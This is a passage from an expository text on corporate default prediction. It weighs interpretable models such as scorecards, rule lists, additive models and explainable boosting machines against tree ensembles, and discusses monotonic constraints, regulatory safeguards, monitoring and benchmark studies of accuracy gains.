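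Even an explanation that reproduces a model's forecasts can give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear formula that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only things that are correlated with race, such as age. Similarly, if property developers carry the most debt, an explanation might attribute a bond's default forecast to the issuer's sector when the model uses only the issuer's debt. An investor who believed that explanation would sell the bonds of developers that owe very little.

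Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes forecast better than readable models on structured data with meaningful inputs, which would include tables of financial ratios. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the forecasts significantly. Rudin, who says her work has included financial risk assessment, also reports that she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. This is one researcher's experience, and the size of any accuracy gap in predicting corporate defaults has to be measured.

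Two of her other arguments apply well to bond investing. An analyst often knows something that is not in the data, such as a pending lawsuit. With a readable model, the analyst can see that no input covers the lawsuit and adjust the PD, whereas with a black box the analyst might count it twice. Long lists of inputs also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of the forms will have at least one.

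Rudin also counts a secret formula as a black box, however simple, so her argument extends to default scores that vendors sell without publishing the formula. She suggests two possible rules. The stricter would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Rudin and five colleagues return to the stricter rule in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), where they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the black box. They expect that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions.

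### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's dilemma assumes that an explanation is a substitute for the model. LIME and rule extraction fit this assumption because both build a second model. SHAP fits it less well, because its contributions add up exactly to one issuer's forecast but can't be used to forecast anything for another issuer. Rudin answers that many such methods summarise predictions, and that people should call the results summaries instead of explanations. But a summary can be accurate without replacing what it summarises, so her argument is weaker against SHAP than against LIME.

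Another reply is that readable models need explaining too. *No silver bullet* points out that the reasons a person reads off a decision tree can include irrelevant ones. Suppose a tree splits companies first by whether they are short of cash and then by whether their leverage exceeds 70%. It predicts default for every company above 70%. Below 70%, its prediction for companies that are short of cash also depends on their losses. For an issuer with little cash and leverage of 85%, there seem to be two reasons for the prediction, but the tree would have predicted default even if the issuer had plenty of cash. Software can quickly remove all the irrelevant conditions from a tree's explanation, so this is a much smaller problem than explaining a black box.

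The objection that matters most to investors is that some problems are too complicated for readable models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument from medicine that doctors must use whatever technology leads to the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. A fund manager could make the same argument about clients' returns. It holds only if the opaque model performs better, which Rudin disputes.

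### Scorecards and short lists of rules

A scorecard sorts each input into bands and gives each band a fixed number of points. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, set out the usual method for consumer loans, which works the same way for companies. The analyst first calculates a weight of evidence for each band:

WoE = ln[(band's share of all survivors) / (band's share of all defaulters)]

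Here is a made-up example with 10,000 companies, of which 200 defaulted:

| Leverage | Survivors | Defaulters | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 4,900 (50%) | 40 (20%) | +0.92 | +26 |
| 40% to 70% | 3,920 (40%) | 80 (40%) | 0 | 0 |
| Above 70% | 980 (10%) | 80 (40%) | −1.39 | −40 |

Every 20 points doubles the odds of survival, so a company in the top band has a quarter of the average odds. With more inputs, a logistic regression sets the weight of each one, and leverage would usually get less weight than it does here because it overlaps with measures such as interest coverage. A loan officer can add up the points by hand. The drawback is that the score can jump suddenly. A company with leverage of 71% scores 40 points less than one with 69%.

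Rudin prefers scorecards with only a few inputs and small whole-number points, where an algorithm chooses the inputs and points together. Rounding the weights of a finished logistic regression is easier, but she says the resulting scorecard tends to be less accurate.

Her own group works on lists of if-then rules as well. Ordinary tree software picks one split at a time, and Rudin says it might use 200 conditions where five would do. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the best list as a whole:

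minimise [share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules]

If λ is 0.01, the list gets another rule only if that rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS.

This formula would fail on most bond data without changes. In the sample of Chinese issuers, predicting survival every time is wrong in only 0.77% of cases. With λ at 0.01, a rule must cut the error rate by a full percentage point to be included, which is impossible here, so the best list has no rules. The analyst would have to penalise missed defaults far more heavily than false alarms, or make λ much smaller.

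### Additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) keeps the sum in logistic regression but replaces each straight line with a curve:

ln[PD / (1 − PD)] = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

*DNAMite* (2024), a paper about additive models that predict the timing of events, defines a glass box as a model that a collection of simple plots can describe completely. A GAM qualifies because it needs only one plot per input. The curve for leverage might have these values:

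| Leverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the log-odds | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +1.9 |
| PD | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 12.0% |

The PDs are for an issuer whose other inputs would give it a PD of 2%. The curve is almost flat up to 40% and steep above 70%. It resembles the accumulated local effects plots of the Italian random forest, but those show an average over companies that may respond differently. In the GAM, every issuer with leverage of 80% gets the same +1.2. If an analyst thinks the curve is too steep between 70% and 80%, she can flatten it and know which forecasts will change.

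The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as free software from Microsoft. It builds its curves out of small trees:

1. The software starts with the same forecast for every company and fits a small tree to the errors, using leverage alone. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the forecast.
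2. It does the same with interest coverage alone, and then with each of the other inputs in turn.
3. It repeats the whole cycle many times. The steps are so small that the order of the inputs doesn't matter.
4. It adds up all the leverage trees to get one leverage curve, and does the same for every other input.

XGBoost also adds up small trees, but one tree can mix several inputs, so the total does not separate into one curve per input. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM's contributions as exact explanations of each prediction, and rates the EBM as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests.

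A plain GAM cannot represent interactions in the log-odds. In the earlier example of leverage and interest coverage, it would give a PD of 9.7% instead of 12%, as would a logistic regression. Adding a term that depends on both inputs, f(leverage, coverage), can supply the missing 0.24 in the log-odds, and the analyst can plot this term as a surface. The EBM automatically searches for useful pairs of inputs. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) suggests adding only a few interaction terms, where the model's errors or knowledge of the subject indicate that they are needed.

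GAMI-Net also combines curves for single variables with surfaces for pairs of variables. It fits each one with a small neural network and restricts them so that a pair's surface does not include effects that belong in the separate curves. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) identifies the EBM and penalised logistic tree regression as promising. The latter uses the splits of shallow trees as inputs to a logistic regression.

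### When there are too many curves to read

A widely used dataset of Polish companies has 64 financial ratios. A GAM that used them all would have 64 curves, and there are 2,016 possible pairs of ratios. Each plot might be easy to read, but Rudin herself notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Someone who looks through 64 curves may not understand the model much better than someone who looks through 64 SHAP charts, although the curves show exactly how the model uses each ratio.

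The curves can also be misleading when read one at a time. If a GAM has two overlapping inputs for cash, as the Italian random forest did, one cash curve may fall too steeply and the other may rise to compensate.

*BAM* (2026) aims to make it easier to check whether what an additive model has learned makes sense, by restricting every function of two inputs to a simple form. In the paper's example, three charts and a constant are enough to predict which passengers survived the *Titanic*, though a model of bond defaults would probably need more.

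Kanziga and colleagues keep the scorecard and train boosted trees to correct its errors. On Taiwanese credit-card data their hybrid had an AUC of 0.776, which was 0.057 higher than logistic regression and level with XGBoost. For each borrower they report how much of the forecast comes from the scorecard:

ρ = scorecard PD / (scorecard PD + size of the correction)

Kanziga and colleagues call a forecast fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9 and driven by machine learning if it is below 0.7. This measure would work badly for bond issuers, because most have low PDs and even a small correction would class their forecasts as driven by machine learning. With a correction of half a percentage point, ρ is 0.98 for an issuer with a scorecard PD of 20% but 0.67 for one with a scorecard PD of 1%. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that ρ is biased towards borrowers with high scorecard probabilities,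 and suggest trying a version in log-odds.

### Forbidding PD to fall as leverage rises

A bank can also keep its tree ensemble and rule out the forecasts that make least sense. A monotonic constraint on leverage requires that, for any two levels a and b with b greater than a,

PD(leverage = b, other inputs) ≥ PD(leverage = a, other inputs)

XGBoost and LightGBM enforce this constraint while they grow each tree. They reject a split at 70% leverage if it would give the more indebted companies a lower value than the others. They also limit the values further down each branch so that later splits can't reverse the order. Since no tree's output falls as leverage rises, the sum of the outputs can't fall either.

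This is a guarantee about every possible issuer, which a chart of averages cannot provide. But the constraints don't make five hundred trees any easier to read, and Rudin places such models at the lightly constrained end of her range.

The guarantee is also limited to changes in leverage with all other inputs fixed. Suppose a model includes both liabilities and equity as shares of total assets. The two normally add up to 100%, so neither can change alone. If the analyst constrains only the first, the model can still give a lower PD to a company that borrows more, because borrowing also lowers its equity ratio. The analyst therefore has to constrain every version of the same quantity.

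Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much accuracy models lose under these constraints. He trained three boosting programs, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, on five public datasets with and without the constraints, using the same training and test cases each time. Four of the datasets cover consumers, and only the Polish one covers companies. The table shows the average loss across the three programs, as a percentage of the unconstrained score. A loss of 2.4% would lower an AUC of 0.80 to 0.78.

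| Dataset | Borrowers | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | Consumers | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Consumers | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | Consumers | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | Consumers | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | Companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

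Koklev concludes that well-chosen constraints often reduce predictive performance only slightly, especially in large portfolios. That is fair for consumer loans, but the results for companies are worse. On the Polish company data, PR-AUC, which matters more when defaults are rare, fell by between 14% and 16%. Koklev attributes this drop to having too many constraints (41) for so few companies. Performance fell very little on the much smaller German dataset, but only four constraints were used there. With only one corporate dataset, nobody can tell whether the larger drop was caused by the number of constraints or by something about company accounts.

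The estimates are also imprecise. The Polish training data contain only about 350 bankruptcies, and the 95% intervals for the loss of AUC run from 0.1% to 4.6% across the three programs. The split between training and test companies was random, so an unconstrained model could gain from patterns peculiar to those years. A test on data from later years might show a smaller loss. Lending Club was the only dataset that Koklev tested on later loans, and there the constraints barely reduced AUC.

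### Constraints that are wrong for some companies

Koklev also deliberately reversed the constraints, for example by forbidding PD to fall as income rises. XGBoost's average loss of AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on Give Me Some Credit it reached 21.2%. But on the Polish data, the wrong constraints reduced AUC by only about 1.6 times as much as the right ones. Koklev takes this to mean that constraints in either direction hurt performance on these data. Alternatively, some of the supposedly right directions may be wrong for many of the companies.

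Koklev's constraint on interest coverage, for example, works backwards for loss-making companies, which are the ones a default model most needs to get right. It requires PD not to rise when operating profit divided by financial expenses goes up, which is sensible for profitable companies. But suppose two companies each lose $10 million, and the first has an interest bill of $5 million and the second $20 million. Their coverage is −2 and −0.5. The second company is in more trouble, but its ratio is higher, so the constraint pushes its PD down relative to the first company's. Other inputs may make up for this.

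A relationship can also change direction partway. For example, a constraint on sales growth would remove one side of the U-shaped curve in the Italian random forest. Even leverage can be a problem if some companies have little debt because no bank will lend to them. Koklev advises banks to leave such inputs unconstrained and to look at the unconstrained model's curves before deciding which inputs to constrain. A bank could also add a separate input for losses, or constrain an input only over the range where the direction is clear, though the software Koklev tested can't do the latter directly because it constrains an input everywhere or not at all.

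### Readable models for large companies and their bonds

The consumer datasets provide little evidence about bond issuers. In *Benchmarking alternative interpretable machine learning models for corporate probability of default*, Jacobs (2024) studied large North American companies with public credit ratings, a population much closer to bond issuers. Jacobs, a model developer and validator at the American bank PNC, used about 200,000 quarterly observations from 1990 to 2015 to compare a logistic regression with an EBM, GAMI-Net and a deep neural network.

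The network counts as interpretable here because software can translate it exactly into a set of linear formulas, each valid for a particular range of inputs. This is possible because each unit is either on or off, and the network is linear as long as the same units stay on. However, the number of formulas can grow very quickly as the network gets larger.

All the newer models beat the logistic regression, but the gain was modest, especially on data Jacobs had not used for fitting. He also found a "complete lack of consistency" in which risk factors mattered most, across models and across measures of importance. He therefore doubts that the gain is worthwhile where a model must pass validation.

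These results support Rudin in one respect, since the simplest readable model did nearly as well as the others. They also show a limit of readable models. When leverage and interest coverage rise and fall together, the data may not settle how much each one contributes to default risk, and two models with similar accuracy can weight them differently. Each model's curves describe that model exactly, but the two sets of curves can't both be correct explanations of why companies default.

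Researchers have also applied readable models to other questions about bonds. According to *Why Bonds Fail Differently?* (2025), Nazemi and Fabozzi showed in 2024 that EBMs and GAMI-Net can effectively predict recovery rates, the share of their money that bondholders get back after a default. In *Glass Box Machine Learning and Corporate Bond Returns* (2024), Bell, Kakhbod and colleagues, including Nazemi, used a machine-learning model with an interpretable structure to predict bond returns from a large set of bond characteristics. They report state-of-the-art performance and say they have overcome the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the study in 2026.

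Bell and colleagues classify their paper under neural networks, so the model may be related to GAMI-Net. They found nonlinear effects and interactions, notably with economic uncertainty and the term structure, which is how interest rates vary with the length of a loan. These effects were stronger for small companies and long-dated bonds. A portfolio manager can see from the model's structure which kinds of bonds it will favour.

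However, the study predicts returns, not defaults. A bond's return is its interest plus the change in its price, and it depends heavily on market interest rates. Every traded bond has a return each month, whereas a default model may have only a few dozen defaults to learn from. Heavy debt raises an issuer's PD, but it may also go with higher average returns because investors demand a higher yield. A readable model that matches a black box on returns could still be worse at ranking issuers by default risk.

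## Judging models by results and adding safeguards

Rudin's stricter rule would ban a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so it leaves open what a bank or investor should do when the black box is clearly better. Supporters of judging models by their results argue that rejecting the better forecast costs money too.

Suppose an investor holds $10 million of bonds from each of 1,000 issuers. Twenty of the issuers will default within a year, and she will lose 60% of her money in each default. She is willing to sell the bonds of the 100 issuers that look riskiest. A readable model puts 12 of the 20 defaulters among those 100, and a tree ensemble puts 14 there. Using the readable model would leave her with two more defaults, which would cost her $12 million, or 0.12% of the portfolio, over the year, assuming she could have sold before prices fell.

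Poor forecasts also lead to mispriced bonds. If a model estimates an issuer's PD at 1% when it should be 3%, the expected loss appears to be 0.6% a year instead of 1.8%. A bond that yields 1.2 percentage points more than a safe one then seems to leave the investor 0.6 points ahead, when she should expect to be 0.6 points behind. If the model overstates the PD, a sound company pays too much to borrow.

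Pérez-Cruz and colleagues likewise argue that a regulatory ban on complex models could keep banks and insurers from managing their risks well, and would give them less reason to develop better models. Their paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors, but the views are their own. They propose allowing some models that are hard to explain, with stricter conditions when more depends on the forecast.

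### Earning an exception

For critical decisions, supervisors could still start by requiring a bank either to use a model that people can understand or to explain its black box well enough, probably with several methods. A bank that wants a complex model would then have to justify the complexity by comparing the model with challenger models, which are alternatives run on the same cases. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want to see how much better the complex model does in scenarios with very different inputs.

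For bond defaults, the challenger might be a logistic regression or an explainable boosting machine, and the scenarios should include a recession. The challenger also has to be well specified, because almost any ensemble would seem worth its complexity when compared with a poor model, such as the regression in the Italian bankruptcy study, which treated region 8 as twice region 4.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' bolder proposal is to waive the explainability standard for complex models that fail it but perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. They would grant the waiver only if the explainability gap is limited, and would also consider how risky the use is. They don't say how to measure the gap. A bank that can show how its ensemble responds to each input might qualify even if it cannot trace every forecast exactly, but one that buys PDs from a vendor without knowing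 the inputs probably should not.

When defaults are rare, it is hard to show that one model is clearly better than another. Suppose an ensemble and a regression flag the same number of companies in a test with 40 defaulters. Both models catch 25 of them, the ensemble alone catches another seven, and the regression alone catches three. The ensemble therefore catches 32 and the regression 28, but if the models were equally good, the ensemble would still lead by at least this much about 17% of the time by chance. With four times as many defaulters and the same proportions, that chance falls below 1%. A bank with 200 issuers and an average default rate of 1% would need 80 years to observe those 160 defaults, so it would have to use historical data from many lenders or from the whole bond market.

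Some banks have already turned down complex models after this kind of comparison. The FSB (Financial Stability Board), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes one case in its June 2026 consultation report on sound practices for adopting AI. A large bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business, but the model did not consistently beat the existing one as expected, and its training data did not represent the data it would be used on. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. The Bank of Japan announced the final version of the FSB's report in October 2026.

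### Testing, monitoring and stopping the model

The first safeguard attached to a waiver would be frequent stability tests, some of them run by outsiders. A bank could retrain its ensemble ten times on different random samples of the same companies and compare the PDs. If one issuer's PD stays between 1.8% and 2.2%, the choice of sample hardly matters. If another's ranges from 0.8% to 5%, its expected loss could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 3% a year, and nobody can say whether its bonds are cheap. The bank could also raise an issuer's leverage in the data from 69.9% to 70.1% and check that the PD does not jump. The bank can run these tests without waiting for new defaults, but passing them does not show that the PDs are accurate.

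Monitoring means comparing the model's current output with its output when the bank approved it. Lenders often use the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − aᵢ) ln(cᵢ / aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of issuers in PD band i at approval and cᵢ is the share now. For example:

| PD band | At approval | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 70% | 55% | 0.036 |
| 1% to 5% | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
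| Above 5% | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.155 |

A common rule of thumb is to investigate any index value between 0.1 and 0.25. The cause may be a fault in the model or a real increase in the issuers' risk, and the index does not show which.

How often to check a model depends on how it changes. In the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a presentation to banks, supervisors warned that a review every six months may be too infrequent for a model that recalibrates itself. They also suggested adding up changes that are too small to matter individually. Twelve monthly updates that each lower default probabilities by 4% would together lower them by 39%.

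If defaults are 1.5 times the forecast, the bank can multiply every PD by 1.5 while it looks for the cause. The FSB accepts such adjustments but regards many of them as temporary. Multiplying every PD by 1.5 corrects their overall level but leaves the ranking of issuers unchanged, so it would not help an investor who had sold the wrong bonds.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also propose circuit breakers, which automatically stop a model in extreme or unexpected conditions. A breaker for a bond model might trip when many issuers have inputs outside the range of the training data, or when the portfolio's expected loss doubles within a week. Unlike a trading algorithm, a default model needs a replacement when it is switched off, because the investor still owns the bonds and needs a PD for each one. The Bank of England's supervisors suggest approving a fallback model in advance, because an AI model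 may deteriorate too abruptly for anyone to repair it in time. The readable challenger is an obvious candidate for this fallback.

It is hard to decide when a circuit breaker should switch off a model. The default rate among S&P's rated issuers rose about elevenfold between 2007 and 2009, and a good model's predicted default probabilities should have risen steeply too. A breaker that tripped whenever the average predicted probability doubled could have switched off a model that was correctly predicting more defaults.

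### Limits for models that set bank capital

Banks that use their own PDs to set their capital have a reason to prefer low ones, since a lower PD usually means less capital. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest two ways to allow limited use of complex models in setting capital.

One safeguard is to restrict complex models to certain kinds of risk and exposures. A supervisor might allow an ensemble for speculative-grade companies, where there are enough defaults to test it, and require a simpler method for investment-grade ones. At S&P's 2024 investment-grade default rate of 0.03%, a bank would expect about one default every seven years among 500 issuers.

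The other safeguard is a stricter output floor. A bank's required capital depends on its risk-weighted assets, and the Basel III floor keeps that total from falling below 72.5% of the figure from standard formulas. If the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. A floor of 85% for complex models, for instance, would raise this to $85 billion, though Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't propose a number.

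A floor limits the damage if the model is too optimistic, whatever the reason, and nobody needs to understand the model to apply it. But if the ensemble correctly finds that a bank's borrowers are safer than the formulas assume, the stricter floor cancels more of the saving in capital. This weakens the incentive for better models, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want to preserve.

### Waiting for defaults to reveal a fault

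The FSB gives fraud detection as an example of a use where better predictions may justify less explainability. It says AI may need to be more explainable where a firm relies on it heavily for credit decisions or other decisions that greatly affect customers. Errors in a fraud model also show up soon, because banks see many frauds and often learn about them within weeks, whereas a faulty default model may appear to work for years.

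If a model gives a portfolio of 200 issuers an average PD of 1% when the true figure is 2%, the bank will expect two defaults a year when it should expect four. Suppose the bank raises an alarm only if there would be less than a 5% chance of that many defaults or more under a correct model. For a single year, that means six or more defaults. Although the average PD is half what it should be, the chance of an alarm in any one year is only 21%. If the bank pools five years of results, the threshold is 16 defaults and the chance of an alarm rises to about 85%, but by then many of the bonds it bought at the wrong price will have matured or defaulted.

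This calculation is generous because it assumes that defaults are independent and arrive at a steady rate, when they actually come in waves. A group of 200 typical S&P issuers would have had fewer than one default in a year at the 2007 rate and about eight at the 2009 rate. A model that was right on average over both years would have seemed to predict too many defaults in 2007 and too few in 2009. And if one recession causes twenty defaults, the bank learns much less from them than from twenty defaults with different causes in different years.

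The best reason to want an explanation as well as a good record is that an explanation can reveal errors that past results hide. An ensemble trained on years of easy credit, when companies could always refinance large debts as they fell due, may assign no extra risk to short-term debt. Each quiet year will seem to confirm this, until lenders stop refinancing and the predictions are wrong for many issuers at once. A validator who looked at a chart of PD against short-term debt could have questioned the flat line before any company defaulted.

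Scorecards share this weakness, because their PDs are just as hard to check against a handful of defaults. People can inspect a scorecard's reasoning while they wait for more defaults, but a plausible formula may still be wrong. The shortage of defaults also makes it hard to prove that an ensemble is either better or worse than a scorecard.

### Checks that do not need defaults

Supporters of the results-based approach reply that a bank can find many faults without waiting for outcomes. Benchmarking, which compares one model with another, is especially helpful when there are too few outcomes to test against, according to the FSB, and works best when the other model uses different data or methods. For listed companies, a Merton model based on share prices is a natural benchmark for an ensemble based on company accounts.

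Bond prices provide another check on a model's estimated probability of default (PD). If a bond yields 3 percentage points more than a safe one and investors expect to lose 60% in a default, the extra yield would cover a PD of 5%. The actual PD is probably lower, because investors also want to be paid for bearing risk and for holding a bond that is hard to sell. But if the model's estimate is only 0.3%, analysts should investigate the gap.

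A complex model improves on the benchmark where the two disagree and the model turns out to be right. When the ensemble gives a default probability of 0.3% and bond prices imply several percent, the bond may be underpriced or the ensemble may be wrong. Analysts can use the comparison to choose which issuers to examine, but they need some explanation of the forecast to examine them properly.

Analysts can use stress tests to find forecasts that make no economic sense. An analyst might cut every issuer's earnings by 30%, raise its borrowing costs by 3 percentage points and recalculate the PDs. If the PDs fall for heavily indebted companies, the analyst has found a fault in the model without waiting for companies to default. Stress tests can also reveal a limitation of standard tree ensembles. If no company in the training data paid more than 6% interest, no tree can have a threshold above 6%,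 so the model will give a company the same PD at 9% as at 6%. These tests cover only the conditions that someone thinks to try, and the analyst has to judge what a sensible answer would be.

If such controls cannot bring the risk within the firm's own limits, the firm should, under the FSB's draft, consider a more explainable model or one without AI, "even if performance is inferior". Better forecasts can therefore justify some tolerance for a black box, but they do not guarantee its approval.

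### Putting a person in the loop

The remaining safeguard is a person who can overrule the model. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. For example, a credit analyst who learns that an issuer has just sold a division to repay its debts might lower the PD that the model based on last quarter's accounts.

Regulators have become more doubtful about relying on human checks. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials, including one from the Bank of England, considered human checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make people responsible for the integrity of the whole process that uses the AI. The warning was not about default models, which don't generate text or other content, but some of the same problems arise with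 them.

The FSB asks whether the person overseeing a model has the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An analyst who sees a PD of 6% and no reasons has little basis for changing it, so human oversight is weakest for models that don't explain their predictions, where it is most needed. Analysts who face questions only after overruling the model have little incentive to intervene and will tend to approve whatever it produces. The incentive to check alarms can also weaken when most are false. Analysts who have to investigate 366 alarms to find 45 defaulters, as in the earlier example of Chinese issuers, may start to dismiss them.

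The FSB suggests recording overrides and looking for patterns such as constant approval. A bank could require a written reason for each change and later compare the model's PD, the analyst's PD and the outcome. But if analysts change 50 PDs a year for issuers with an average default rate of 2%, only about one of those issuers will default each year, which is far too few to tell whether the changes helped.

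Some firms disagree with supporters of readable models. In three discussions with banks and insurers summarised by the Bank of England (2026), participants called the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings untenable for increasingly complex AI. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits around the results. The Bank did not endorse these views, and firms that hope to deploy complex models have an interest in easier validation.

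A combination of human and machine may still work if the bank designs the whole process around it. Lu (2026), a risk officer at Bank of China, argues for such a combination in *Why a hybrid approach works best for AI in credit risk modelling*. Lu thinks AI helps credit models look beyond quarterly reports, but that governance requirements limit full automation.

A bank could build a hybrid by keeping a readable model for the official PD and using a complex one to detect trouble between reports. Suppose the official PD is 2% and the complex model's estimate jumps to 7% after a fall in the issuer's share price and bad news about its main customer. An analyst then has two days to confirm the change or reject it in writing, and a named manager is responsible for how the bank handles all such alerts. The official PD stays explainable, and a fault in the complex model mostly wastes analysts' time.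 But the bank gets no benefit from the complex model when an analyst wrongly rejects an alert, and a bond's price may fall before the analyst decides.

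## How much accuracy complex models add

Tree ensembles usually rank companies by default risk better than readable models do, so banks and investors face a trade-off between accuracy and readability. The ensembles' AUC is mostly 0.01 to 0.04 higher than that of a sound logistic regression with the same inputs, and the gap depends heavily on the data. Some studies report much larger improvements, often because the test was too easy or the simple model was poor.

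### Italian companies with and without credit-register data

*Corporate default forecasting with machine learning* (Moscatelli, Narizzano and colleagues, 2019), an early national-scale study from the Bank of Italy, compared random forests and gradient boosting with logistic regression and other standard models. The machine-learning models were substantially better at ranking companies by default risk when the models used only financial indicators. Their advantage shrank when the models also used data from the national credit register, and it became negligible on a small dataset.

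Ensembles probably add less accuracy when credit register data are available because those data predict default well by themselves. A company that has drawn 98% of its credit is probably in trouble, and a regression can capture this with a single weight. To infer the same thing from the accounts, a model has to combine several ratios whose effects are nonlinear and interact, which ensembles do well. Moscatelli and colleagues also estimated that if lenders used machine-learning ratings, more credit would go to safer and larger borrowers, and lenders would lose less.

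The Bank of Italy has since repeated the exercise with newer data. *Credit Risk Assessment with Stacked Machine Learning* (Columba, Cugliari and Di Virgilio, 2026) compares machine learning with S-ICAS, the statistical model that the central bank uses to assess companies whose loans serve as collateral in its lending to banks. The figures here come from *Bankit* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason, and are based on more than 2.5 million observations from 2014 to 2023. Random forests and XGBoost improved the ranking by 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points in the part of the model that uses accounts, and by 0.5 to 1.5 points in the part that uses credit behaviour. At the midpoints of these ranges, the gain on credit data was about a third of the gain on accounts. The summary does not specify the measure. If it is the Gini ratio, the gains in AUC are half as large.

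*The Bank of Italy's statistical model for the credit assessment* (Narizzano, Orlandi and Scalia, 2024) describes S-ICAS as a logistic regression that already uses machine learning to transform some inputs whose effect on default is nonlinear. This makes it a demanding benchmark, because the reported gains are in addition to those from modelling the most obvious nonlinear effects. Narizzano and colleagues also found that S-ICAS separates healthy companies from risky ones better as company size increases. Bond issuers are large, so ensembles may improve accuracy less for them.

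Columba and colleagues got the best results from a model that combines a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network, and iason reports that its advantage was clearest during the Covid-19 pandemic and its aftermath. However, the researchers consider machine learning too hard to interpret to fully replace the existing model, S-ICAS. They suggest that analysts use both and examine the companies on which the two disagree.

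### American bond issuers tested on later years

Bond investors seldom see credit-register data, but they have share prices for listed issuers. Raab tested what machine learning adds in that situation. His models used four measures of cash, profits, size and leverage, and four from the stock market: recent returns, the share price, its volatility, and the ratio of the company's market value to its book value. The benchmark was a logistic regression on the same untransformed inputs. Each model predicted whether a company would default in a particular month, using data from 1, 6, 12 or 24 months earlier.

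Raab's out-of-time test covers 2008 to 2020, a period with about 600 defaults. These are the AUCs for forecasts made 12 months ahead:

| Inputs | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.8405 | 0.8546 | 0.8624 |
| Cash, profits, size and leverage | 0.8177 | 0.8213 | 0.8233 |
| Stock-market inputs | 0.7744 | 0.8079 | 0.8107 |

With all eight inputs, XGBoost's AUC was 0.022 higher than the regression's, and a neural network's was slightly lower than the regression's, at 0.8368. With only the first four inputs, Raab could not distinguish any of the leads from chance. Better data helped as much as a better algorithm. Adding the stock-market inputs raised the regression's AUC by 0.023, and the regression with eight inputs beat XGBoost with four.

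Differences in the companies and inputs may explain the apparent contradiction between the weak result for the first four inputs and Moscatelli and colleagues' finding that gains were largest where models had only financial indicators. Raab used a short list of measures that earlier researchers had already found to work, and scaled several of them by market values. The Italian data include many small, unlisted companies, whose accounts are probably noisier and leave more room for an ensemble to improve predictions.

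Raab's results also show how misleading it is to test a model on its own training data. On that data, the forest beat the regression by 0.101 at the 12-month horizon. The lead fell to 0.020 on a random sample he held back from the same years, and to 0.014 on the later years. XGBoost's lead was 0.024 on the random sample and 0.022 on the later years, so the random split overstated its lead very little. One reason may be that each default in Raab's data occupies a single month, so no default appears in both the training set and the test set.

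With all eight inputs, the forest's AUC was 3.9% higher than the regression's at one month, 3.1% at six months and 1.7% at twelve, but 4.8% higher at 24 months. Raab concludes that machine learning has its greatest advantage at short horizons because nonlinear effects fade with time, but the results for the later years don't fit this conclusion well.

Raising the AUC by 0.022, from 0.8405 to 0.8624, would let an investor catch about 60 of every 100 defaulters instead of about 55. This assumes that she accepts a false alarm rate of 10% and that the scores of defaulters and survivors follow two bell curves of equal width. The earlier investor, with $10 million in each of 1,000 issuers, 20 of which default, would avoid one more default. That would save her about $6 million a year, or 0.06% of the portfolio, if she could sell before the price fell. This amount would matter to a large fund, but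 the fund could easily lose more by misunderstanding its model.

The predicted probabilities improved less than the ranking. At 12 months, the forest's Brier score was only 0.16% lower than the regression's, partly because defaults are rare in these data.

### European companies and a substitute for default

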